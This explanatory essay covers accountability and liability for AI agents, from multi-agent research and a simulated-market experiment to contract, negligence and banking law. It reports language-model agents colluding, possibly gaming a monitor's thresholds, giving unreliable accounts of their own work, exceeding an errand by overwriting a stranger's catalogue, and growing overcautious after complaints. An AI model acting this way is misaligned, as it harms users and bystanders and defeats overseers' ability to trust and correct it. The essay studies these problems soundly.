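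Chopra and Singh applied this to an existing study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. Nurses often failed to report free beds, sometimes because a new patient meant an hour of cumbersome work just before their shift ended. In the new design, the neurosciences department, which takes in patients from the emergency department, commits to the hospital to report a bed as soon as it is free. Those patients often arrived with incomplete laboratory work, so the emergency department commits to completing it. Since overwork is a fair excuse, the hospital lets staff decline assignments beyond their capacity.

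This was an exercise on paper, and Chopra and Singh acknowledge that nobody can force the departments to comply. The commitments would still give the hospital clear grounds for asking the neurosciences department why it had not reported a bed, and the department's nurses might have a good reason. Chopra and Singh separate accountability from punishment partly because breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a nurse saves a life by giving a drug without authorisation.

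### Agreeing on the goal beforehand

Many disputes arise because nobody said what they expected. *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Carol, who hires Bob to fill the holes in her walls and Alice to paint them white. Bob uses a dark filler because he has an open tin of it. Alice then needs twice as much paint as she expected and can't do the job at the agreed price. But nobody had told Bob what colour to use, and Carol had no reason to think about it.

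Baldoni and colleagues propose five principles for a system in which such questions have an answer:

1. Everything that agents may have to account for happens within one organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking on a defined role.
3. Before it takes the role, it must know what powers the role carries.
4. It is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. It must be able to state what it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject those terms.

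In *The AThOS Project*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio use the fifth principle to settle the painting dispute. The painter accepts the job on condition that the wall is white, and the organisation adds this condition to the job of whoever prepares the wall. If Bob accepts that job and then uses dark filler, he has broken his own agreement and has to answer for Alice's failure.

The 2018 paper turns the principles into a fixed exchange of messages that creates commitments. Each has the form C(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*), meaning that *x* commits to *y* to bring about *q* if *p* happens. Slightly simplified, the last two are:

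- C(organisation, agent, the agent agrees to the goal, the organisation supplies what the agent needs)
- C(agent, organisation, the organisation supplies what the agent needs, the agent achieves the goal)

If the organisation doesn't deliver, it has broken the first commitment. The second then lapses, so the agent doesn't have to answer for the goal.

Naming terms protects an agent only against problems it thought of. Under the fifth principle, an agent that asks for too little and then fails is still accountable, because it declared the goal possible when it named its terms. Alice would probably lose the dispute if she had forgotten to mention the colour. A language-model agent that accepts nearly every request without conditions would be accountable for a great deal under this rule. The rule also gives developers a reason to make agents ask questions first. If the consultant's agent had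 accepted the Lisbon trip only on condition that the date was firm, she might have told it that the meeting could move.

### A tree of accounts

Often the person who has to give an account did none of the work. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations*, use a bakery to show how such a person can still give a reliable one. The work is

(knead ∧ heat oven) · bake · sell,

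where ∧ means that both steps must happen, in either order, and · means that one step comes before the next. A customer who has placed an order may ask Harold, the owner, about any part of it. Harold relies on his staff:

- Harold accounts to the customer for the whole order.
  - Mike accounts to Harold for the kneading.
  - Bart accounts to Harold for heating the oven and for the baking.
  - Sheila accounts to Harold for the selling.

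If a customer asks about the baking, Harold asks Bart and passes on the answer. In a larger organisation, Bart might have to ask others. Baldoni and colleagues prove that a tree built by their rules always contains a chain leading from any step to the person at the top. The rules require that some agent has taken responsibility for each basic step. Without that, Harold could promise the customer an account he could not give.

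This accountability procedure has been implemented in JaCaMo, a platform for programming BDI agents. A request for an account is legitimate only if an agreed condition holds, such as the customer having placed an order. The request obliges the other agent to answer, and the requester keeps the right to ask again. Agents can also use the tree before anything goes wrong. For example, Sheila prices the bread by its flour, but she hasn't seen the flour, so she asks Bart, who asks Mike.

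Agents also report failures along the same links. In another example, a contractor that fails to prepare a building site must send an error code to the engineer, who has one plan for a flooded site and another for archaeological remains. Baldoni and colleagues argue that a sanction would help little here, because the contractor may have done its best and still found the site flooded.

The programmer has to anticipate each kind of failure and fix the format of the account. Cranefield and Oren consider the work a practical way to carry out the information phase. However, it assumes fairly similar agents that see the task in the same way, and it does not include open-ended debate. The proof guarantees only that an account can reach Harold. If Mike reports the wrong flour, the error will move up the tree just as a correct report would. That would be a serious problem for a team of language-model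 agents, since a main agent may repeat its subagents' claims without checking them.

### What to record, when to ask and what to change

Cranefield and Oren's paper is a research agenda. They describe problems and sketch possible approaches, but they have not built or tested an accountable agent.

One problem is deciding what counts as a failure. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists five elements that accountability requires: standards, an actor, a forum that questions the actor, a process and consequences. Cranefield and Oren suggest that the standard should usually be good enough performance rather than the best possible. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25, the passenger can't complain that 20 was possible. For rare events, people appeal to best practice. A city that built its drains for the worst storm in 20 years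 can defend itself after the worst in 100 if other cities build to the same standard. Consumer booking agents are so new that there is little established practice to appeal to.

An agent also has to decide what to record before anyone asks. Nian and colleagues write that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". Cranefield and Oren propose that an agent record the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. Judging which facts are relevant is hard, because even a long log can lack the one entry that an inquiry needs. Recording everything would avoid this problem but could expose other people's business if the agent works for several people at once. Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is a provably correct choice and suggest that organisations set rules for what to record.

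The complete record is rarely a good account, because few people have the time or skill to analyse it. A summary is easier to use, but the account-giver decides what to leave out. Cranefield and Oren would start with a summary and add the missing details through the debate, including "what if" questions about how the agent would have acted on other information or under other rules. This works only if the account-taker knows what to ask. The consultant would be safer with a summary and a right to have somebody inspect the record behind it.

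Not every failure is worth an inquiry. If the taxi takes 31 minutes, most passengers won't ask for one, but a passenger who missed an expensive flight may. The benefits of an inquiry are harder to estimate than the costs because many of them go to other people. The consultant could recover €380, while an inquiry into her case could reveal a fault that affects thousands of bookings. If people considered only their own losses, they would ask for too few inquiries. A deployer could reduce this problem by collecting small complaints and investigating those that form a pattern. Software can now search logs for a fraction of a cent each, so most of the cost of an inquiry will probably be the time people spend on the debate and the judgement.

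Remedies also tend to accumulate. Cranefield and Oren mention academics' common complaint that their universities want ever more documents for approval, and expect software agents that hand out remedies to do the same. In the earthquake story, every drone got the new battery check, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it. Cranefield and Oren want to aim each remedy at the agents that need it, but leave open how. Giving each new rule an end date would help somewhat, but it would not have saved the mapping drones, which failed within days, while the extra flights were due to last a week. Before a remedy takes effect, someone also has to ask what it will displace.

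Even a well-aimed remedy can make an agent too cautious. James March and Johan Olsen observed that people who expect to answer for their decisions take fewer risks and resist change. Cranefield and Oren think that rational software designed to reason about accountability should avoid this. I am less sure about language models, which learn from what people write. After one complaint about a lost fare, an agent might start buying €2,000 flexible tickets for meetings that are never rescheduled.

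### Whether sanctions mean anything to software

The main objection to this procedure is that a program has nothing to lose. It owns no money, and nobody has shown that it would mind being switched off. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." On this view, questioning an agent is a pretence unless a person or company faces the consequences.

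Part of the reply is that sanctions are only one of the four remedies. The operator in the earthquake story punished no robot, but the supplies still arrived and the map rule improved. Kun also sees rewards and punishments as ways to steer future behaviour, and ends the procedure with an update to the AI.

For an operator who controls the robots, correcting a robot's rules is more or less debugging. The difference between accountability and debugging matters to people who don't control the agent. The consultant can't debug the airline's software, but if she has standing to demand an account, she can make the airline look into it. Somebody must still have the power to make the airline respond, so the objection is right that software can't be the only party with something at stake.

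Correcting a rule is also less dependable for a language-model agent than for a robot that follows explicit rules. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, come closest to putting such agents through an accountability procedure. In their simulated market, two agents each ran a firm, sold the same two products and tried to maximise profit. Such firms can collude without exchanging a message if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each, using three language models alone and in pairs:

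| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Monitoring with warnings, fines and suspension | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more when it was in place. A new instruction to buy only refundable tickets might fail in the same way if the agent's other instructions push it towards the lowest price. A deployer would do better to block non-refundable purchases in ordinary code. The new map rule is more likely to work because following it doesn't conflict with the robot's goal.

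In the third condition, a program watched the firms' output and market shares. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35% of a round's profit or more, and finally suspend it. Warnings expired, and a fined firm could earn its way back to good standing by competing again. The design relies on a simple condition for deterrence:

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected cost of the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $100 and the program catches it half the time, the sanction has to cost at least $200.

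So a sanction can change what software does even if the software doesn't mind it. These agents had a goal that the fines obstructed, a notice of their standing each round, and notes from earlier rounds. A fine would not deter a travel-booking agent that starts every booking with no memory of earlier ones. Suspension protects others while it lasts, even if it deters no one, but only if the deployer can't bring the same agent back under another name.

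The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices also advised firms on how to recover their standing, which may have helped by itself. The researchers measured collusion with much the same statistics that triggered the sanctions, and they acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy the thresholds without competing properly.

The program judged these agents from market data alone, and nobody asked them to explain themselves, so the experiment covers judgement and sanctions but not debate. Cranefield and Oren suggest using language models as advisers in the debate. They also propose a shared testbed, perhaps a simulated earthquake rescue, in which researchers could test each skill separately, including the ability to tell whether an account correctly explains what an agent did. Language-model agents can already hold the conversation, but their reports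 on their own work are unreliable, so researchers should test that skill first.

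## Who is liable when an agent acts for someone

A fine can change what a program does, but the program can't compensate anyone, so liability has to fall on a person or a company. A single task can lead to several claims.

Suppose the consultant asks her agent to buy a used lens that fits her camera, for up to €400. The agent pays an online shop €390 for a lens that doesn't fit. The shop's terms ban automated buyers, and the agent ticked the box to accept them. While comparing lenses, it opened a catalogue that a hobbyist had spent three years compiling and had accidentally left editable by anyone. The agent mistook the catalogue for its own notes and overwrote it.

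The consultant wants her €390 back, and the hobbyist wants compensation.

### The contract for the lens

In the US, the main law on such purchases is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under the Act, two programs can make a binding contract even if nobody reviews the terms. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* calls it well settled that software can form contracts for its users, although it can't be a party to one or be liable itself. Legally, the agent is the consultant's tool. The shop has to prove that the order came from her agent, but not that she wanted this particular lens.

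The Act's drafters mostly had in mind programs that followed preset instructions. In their official comments, they note that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they leave courts to interpret the Act accordingly.

A buyer can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake, usually by proving that the seller knew of the mistake or should have. This rule is hard to apply when both sides use software. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led trading programs to swap currencies at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them. The court asked what the programmer of the software that profited had known, since the software only did what it was programmed to do. That test does not suit a language-model agent well, because its developer has no particular trade in mind.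 A buyer whose agent orders a lens by mistake at a normal price would probably lose whichever test applied, since the price gives the shop no reason to suspect a mistake.

Another approach applies the law on human agents, such as an assistant who shops for an employer. The assistant can commit the employer to purchases that the employer authorised, or that the employer's conduct led the seller to think were authorised. The €390 lens was within the consultant's budget, so this approach also holds her to the purchase. If the agent had paid €900, the two approaches could differ, because under this one the shop would have to show that she had made the agent appear authorised to spend that much, perhaps by giving it her login.

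An employer can sue a careless assistant, but the consultant can't sue a program to recover the money. She may be able to sue the company that offers it. Stanford Law School warns businesses that a shopping app isn't its user's legal agent but that the business behind it might be. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a court similarly let a job applicant argue that a supplier of hiring software had acted as the employers' agent. If the company is the consultant's legal agent, it owes her reasonable care, and she would have to prove that buying a lens without checking the fitting fell short of that.

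She may not need any of this, because she lives in Vienna, and EU consumers who buy goods online from a business generally have 14 days to send them back without giving a reason. She might have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover flight tickets, so she could not have used it to recover the €380 fare.

### A company's agent speaks for the company

Businesses are also responsible for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and awarded Moffatt about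 C$650 in damages.

Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. He had a screenshot of the conversation. The chatbot's message also linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning would still help the consultant if the airline's agent had told her agent that the €380 fare was refundable. She would need a log of that statement, and a court would have to treat her agent's reliance on it as hers. The court probably should, since the law already treats her agent's purchases as hers.

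### The hobbyist's claim in negligence

The hobbyist has no contract with anyone involved. The most obvious claim is negligence, which requires proof that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

One way to judge reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who decided a case in 1947 about a barge that had broken loose. A party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

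*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent overwrites somebody else's document once in 100,000 errands and the average loss is €3,000. The expected loss is then 3 cents per errand. If a check on who owns a document costs 1 cent per errand and would prevent nearly all such accidents, the deployer should have included it.

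Under the same test, the consultant will usually not be liable. Watching every step would have taken her more time than the agent saved. The hobbyist would have a better claim against her if she had let the agent edit any document it found, or had ignored an earlier accident.

Courts generally ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so a deployer may be liable even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the employer was liable. Damage to files is a foreseeable result of giving software permission to edit them. It would be harder to foresee that an agent sent to buy a lens would start an argument that ended a friendship.

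Under a California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system also can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law doesn't make anybody liable by itself, so the hobbyist would still have to prove carelessness. The deployer could reply that leaving the catalogue open to editing was careless too.

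The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim. Many courts don't allow these claims for purely financial losses, and courts differ on whether lost data counts as property damage.

Some lawyers would rather hold the deployer or user liable without proof that they were careless, as employers are for accidents that employees cause at work. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and it is unclear what would count as wrongdoing by a program. In 2024 the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed judging an AI system's behaviour by the standards that apply to people, without asking what it intended. A human assistant who wiped a stranger's catalogue would have been careless, so under this approach the hobbyist would probably win.

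### Product liability

Under product liability, the hobbyist has to prove only that a defective product caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Agents released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update after that date can count as a new product.

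A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker of the finished agent is liable, and so is the developer of a defective model inside it. A court can order either company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

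These rules would help the hobbyist a good deal. The directive covers the destruction of data, provided the owner doesn't use it for professional purposes, and a contract can't exclude the liability. A camera dealer who lost the same catalogue could not claim for it under the directive. The consultant could not claim for her lens either, because buying the wrong one is a purely financial loss. Companies can defend themselves by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence should rarely succeed for a fault that ordinary testing would expose.

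In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for cases like these, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people prove negligence claims by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The camera dealer therefore has to rely on national law, which varies between EU countries.

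US courts are still working out whether software is a product. In a case about a teenager's suicide in 2024, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims that Character.AI's chatbot app was defectively designed. Even if agents count as products, US law usually doesn't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses.

### The shop's terms, and whether anyone committed a crime

If the agent is the consultant's tool, then she accepted the terms when it ticked the box, and she has broken terms she never saw. An article in Tech Policy Press distinguishes levels of delegation. At one level, an agent may renew a subscription within limits its user has set. At a higher level, it may book, buy and sometimes sign, and others should be able to verify that the user permitted this. A European digital identity wallet could record the agent's spending cap, permitted actions and period of authority.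 That would show the shop what the agent was allowed to do, but not that its user had read the terms.

The shop would gain little by suing her, because it would have to prove a loss and a single order hardly caused one. It could close her account or, more seriously, call the visit unauthorised access, which can be a crime. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use*, for example, define unauthorised entry to include using AI agents designed to get around a restriction.

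A company can't make something a crime just by prohibiting it in its terms. The main US law on unauthorized computer access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets private parties sue, and courts have used those suits to work out what "without authorization" means. In Facebook's suit against the company Power Ventures, an appeals court held in 2016 that users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told Power Ventures to stay out.

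Amazon used the same law against Perplexity over its browser agent, Comet. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The ruling was preliminary, and it concerned a company that knew Amazon objected. A customer who didn't know that would be in a much better legal position.

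Crimes also usually require a guilty state of mind, and a prosecutor would have to show that a person had one. The consultant wanted a lens and did not mean to enter a computer without permission or destroy anyone's catalogue, so she almost certainly committed no crime. If she had told the agent to wipe the catalogue, she would be as guilty as if she had wiped it herself. A deployer might be at risk if it knew its agent kept getting past blocks and did nothing to stop it.

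### Making the agent itself liable

Companies are legal persons without being conscious, so a legislature could give agents the same status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Utah passed a law in 2024 that prohibits recognising AI as a legal person.

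If the law let people sue an agent itself, someone harmed by the agent could sue without working out which company was at fault. But the agent has no money unless somebody gives it some. If the law required each agent to hold €1,000 and the damage came to €3,000, the injured person would lose €2,000, and the deployer might not have to pay any of it. Companies can also have too little money to cover the damage they cause, but they have directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish.

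A legislature could get the benefit without this risk by requiring deployers to insure their agents, as most countries require for cars. The hobbyist could then claim on the insurance, and the deployer would still be liable for any damages above the coverage limit.

### Banks pass the cost to customers

Courts have decided few of these questions, but banks have started to answer some of them in their contracts. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted AI agents were getting into US bank accounts and that several large banks were hurrying to limit the risk.

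In November, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online agreement. If a customer gives an agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even if it goes against the customer's instructions. The same applies if the login leaks and somebody else uses it. The customer is responsible for an agent that exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

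According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests made through an AI tool as the customer's. The terms themselves, which took effect on 24 November, are stronger as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). An agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", and the bank doesn't review what agents do, even if an attacker has manipulated one. Customers must also revoke an agent's access properly, keep evidence that they did, and show it to the bank on request.

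Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, found similar changes at other banks. JPMorgan Chase's terms, changed on 27 October, make customers bear all losses if they let an outside AI into their accounts, and PNC and Citizens have also told customers they are responsible. Wells Fargo seems to be the first to link liability to proof of revocation. Its spokesperson said customers can withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't see it. That is a fair reason to require notice. A consultant at the publisher Wolters Kluwer asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carried on, and the answer to that is less clear.

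Banks already had a similar rule for people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* made customers responsible for all actions by their human delegates, "including those you did not want or intend". But a customer can sue a dishonest delegate. Wells Fargo also offered tools to limit what some delegates could do, so a customer could let an accountant see the balance but not spend the money. Those limits don't apply to an agent that has the customer's own login.

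The terms apply only as far as the law allows. Under the federal Regulation E, US customers who report a lost or stolen bank card within two business days normally lose no more than $50 to a thief. The rule doesn't protect them from someone they gave access to, unless they have told the bank that the permission has ended. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes it as largely settled that this exception covers AI as well as people, even when an agent exceeds its instructions. Colliander reports that no court or regulator has yet decided whether the exception covers AI agents. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether the banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

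With payment cards, by contrast, the bank that issued the card usually reimburses the customer for an unauthorised payment first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). It can then pass the loss to the seller's bank, and finally to the seller, unless the seller can prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the agent had paid €900, the camera shop might lose the money even though it did nothing wrong.

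A bank has a good argument for not covering the loss when an agent buys the wrong lens, since the bank didn't choose the agent and can't tell which lens fits. Its argument is weaker when a hacked agent empties an account, because banks are used to spotting unusual transfers. Banks also have an interest in keeping other companies' agents out. Colliander points out that agents that move savings to the highest interest rate would make banks pay more for deposits that are now cheap.

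### Who should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. It also matters who can afford to pay and who has the evidence, since a right to compensation is worth little to someone who can't prove the claim or collect the money.

| | Could prevent the harm by | Could pay | Could prove what happened with |
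|---|---|---|---|
| User | Setting the task, budget and permissions | Small losses | Instructions and receipts |
| Deployer | Adding checks, limits and requests for approval | Usually, or could insure | The agent's log |
| Developer of the model | Training and testing the model | Usually, except for some free models | Test results, and the model's inputs and outputs if it hosts the model |

The argument for making users pay for an agent's losses is that they choose its task and benefit from it. If somebody else covered every loss, users might give agents vague instructions and far too much access. But users can't inspect an agent or add safeguards to it, and in studies they often miss its mistakes. The consultant acted sensibly by setting a budget and asking for a lens that fits.

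A developer can fix a fault in its model for every product that uses it, which is a strong reason to make the developer liable for such faults. But the developer often doesn't know what tools and permissions a deployer will add, and these affect how much harm a fault can do. For example, a model that sometimes confuses two documents does little harm in a product that can only read them.

I think the deployer should usually pay first. It can use ordinary code to block an overwrite, and it can spread the cost of the remaining accidents across all errands. If one errand in 10,000 causes a €400 loss, covering the losses costs 4 cents per errand. The deployer could then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. Users should pay if they ordered the harm or ignored a clear warning.

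Holding the deployer liable raises two serious difficulties. One faulty update could cause thousands of losses on the same day, which a small deployer couldn't afford and an insurer might refuse to cover. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer is both user and deployer, so they may have no wealthier party to sue.

Making the deployer liable by law would also change little if it could disclaim that liability by contract. Consumer terms for AI services commonly limit the provider's liability to a small sum. Such a limit doesn't bind the hobbyist, who never agreed to it, but it could leave the consultant with the loss after her bank turned her down.

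Evidence is the weakest point for every party. In an example from Fortune (2026), an agent buys a shirt when its user asked it only to find one. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) similarly notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

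Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses "mandates", cryptographically signed statements of what the user wants. A mandate for "a lens under €400" would prove that a €900 payment broke the limit. It would not settle a dispute over a €390 lens that didn't fit the user's camera unless it also named the camera. US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill defines a class of agents authorised to act for a user.

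Usually only the deployer can show both the instruction and each step that followed. Courts could therefore extend the EU's disclosure rule to ordinary contract and negligence claims. If a deployer could not or would not produce the log, the court would presume that its agent had made the mistake.
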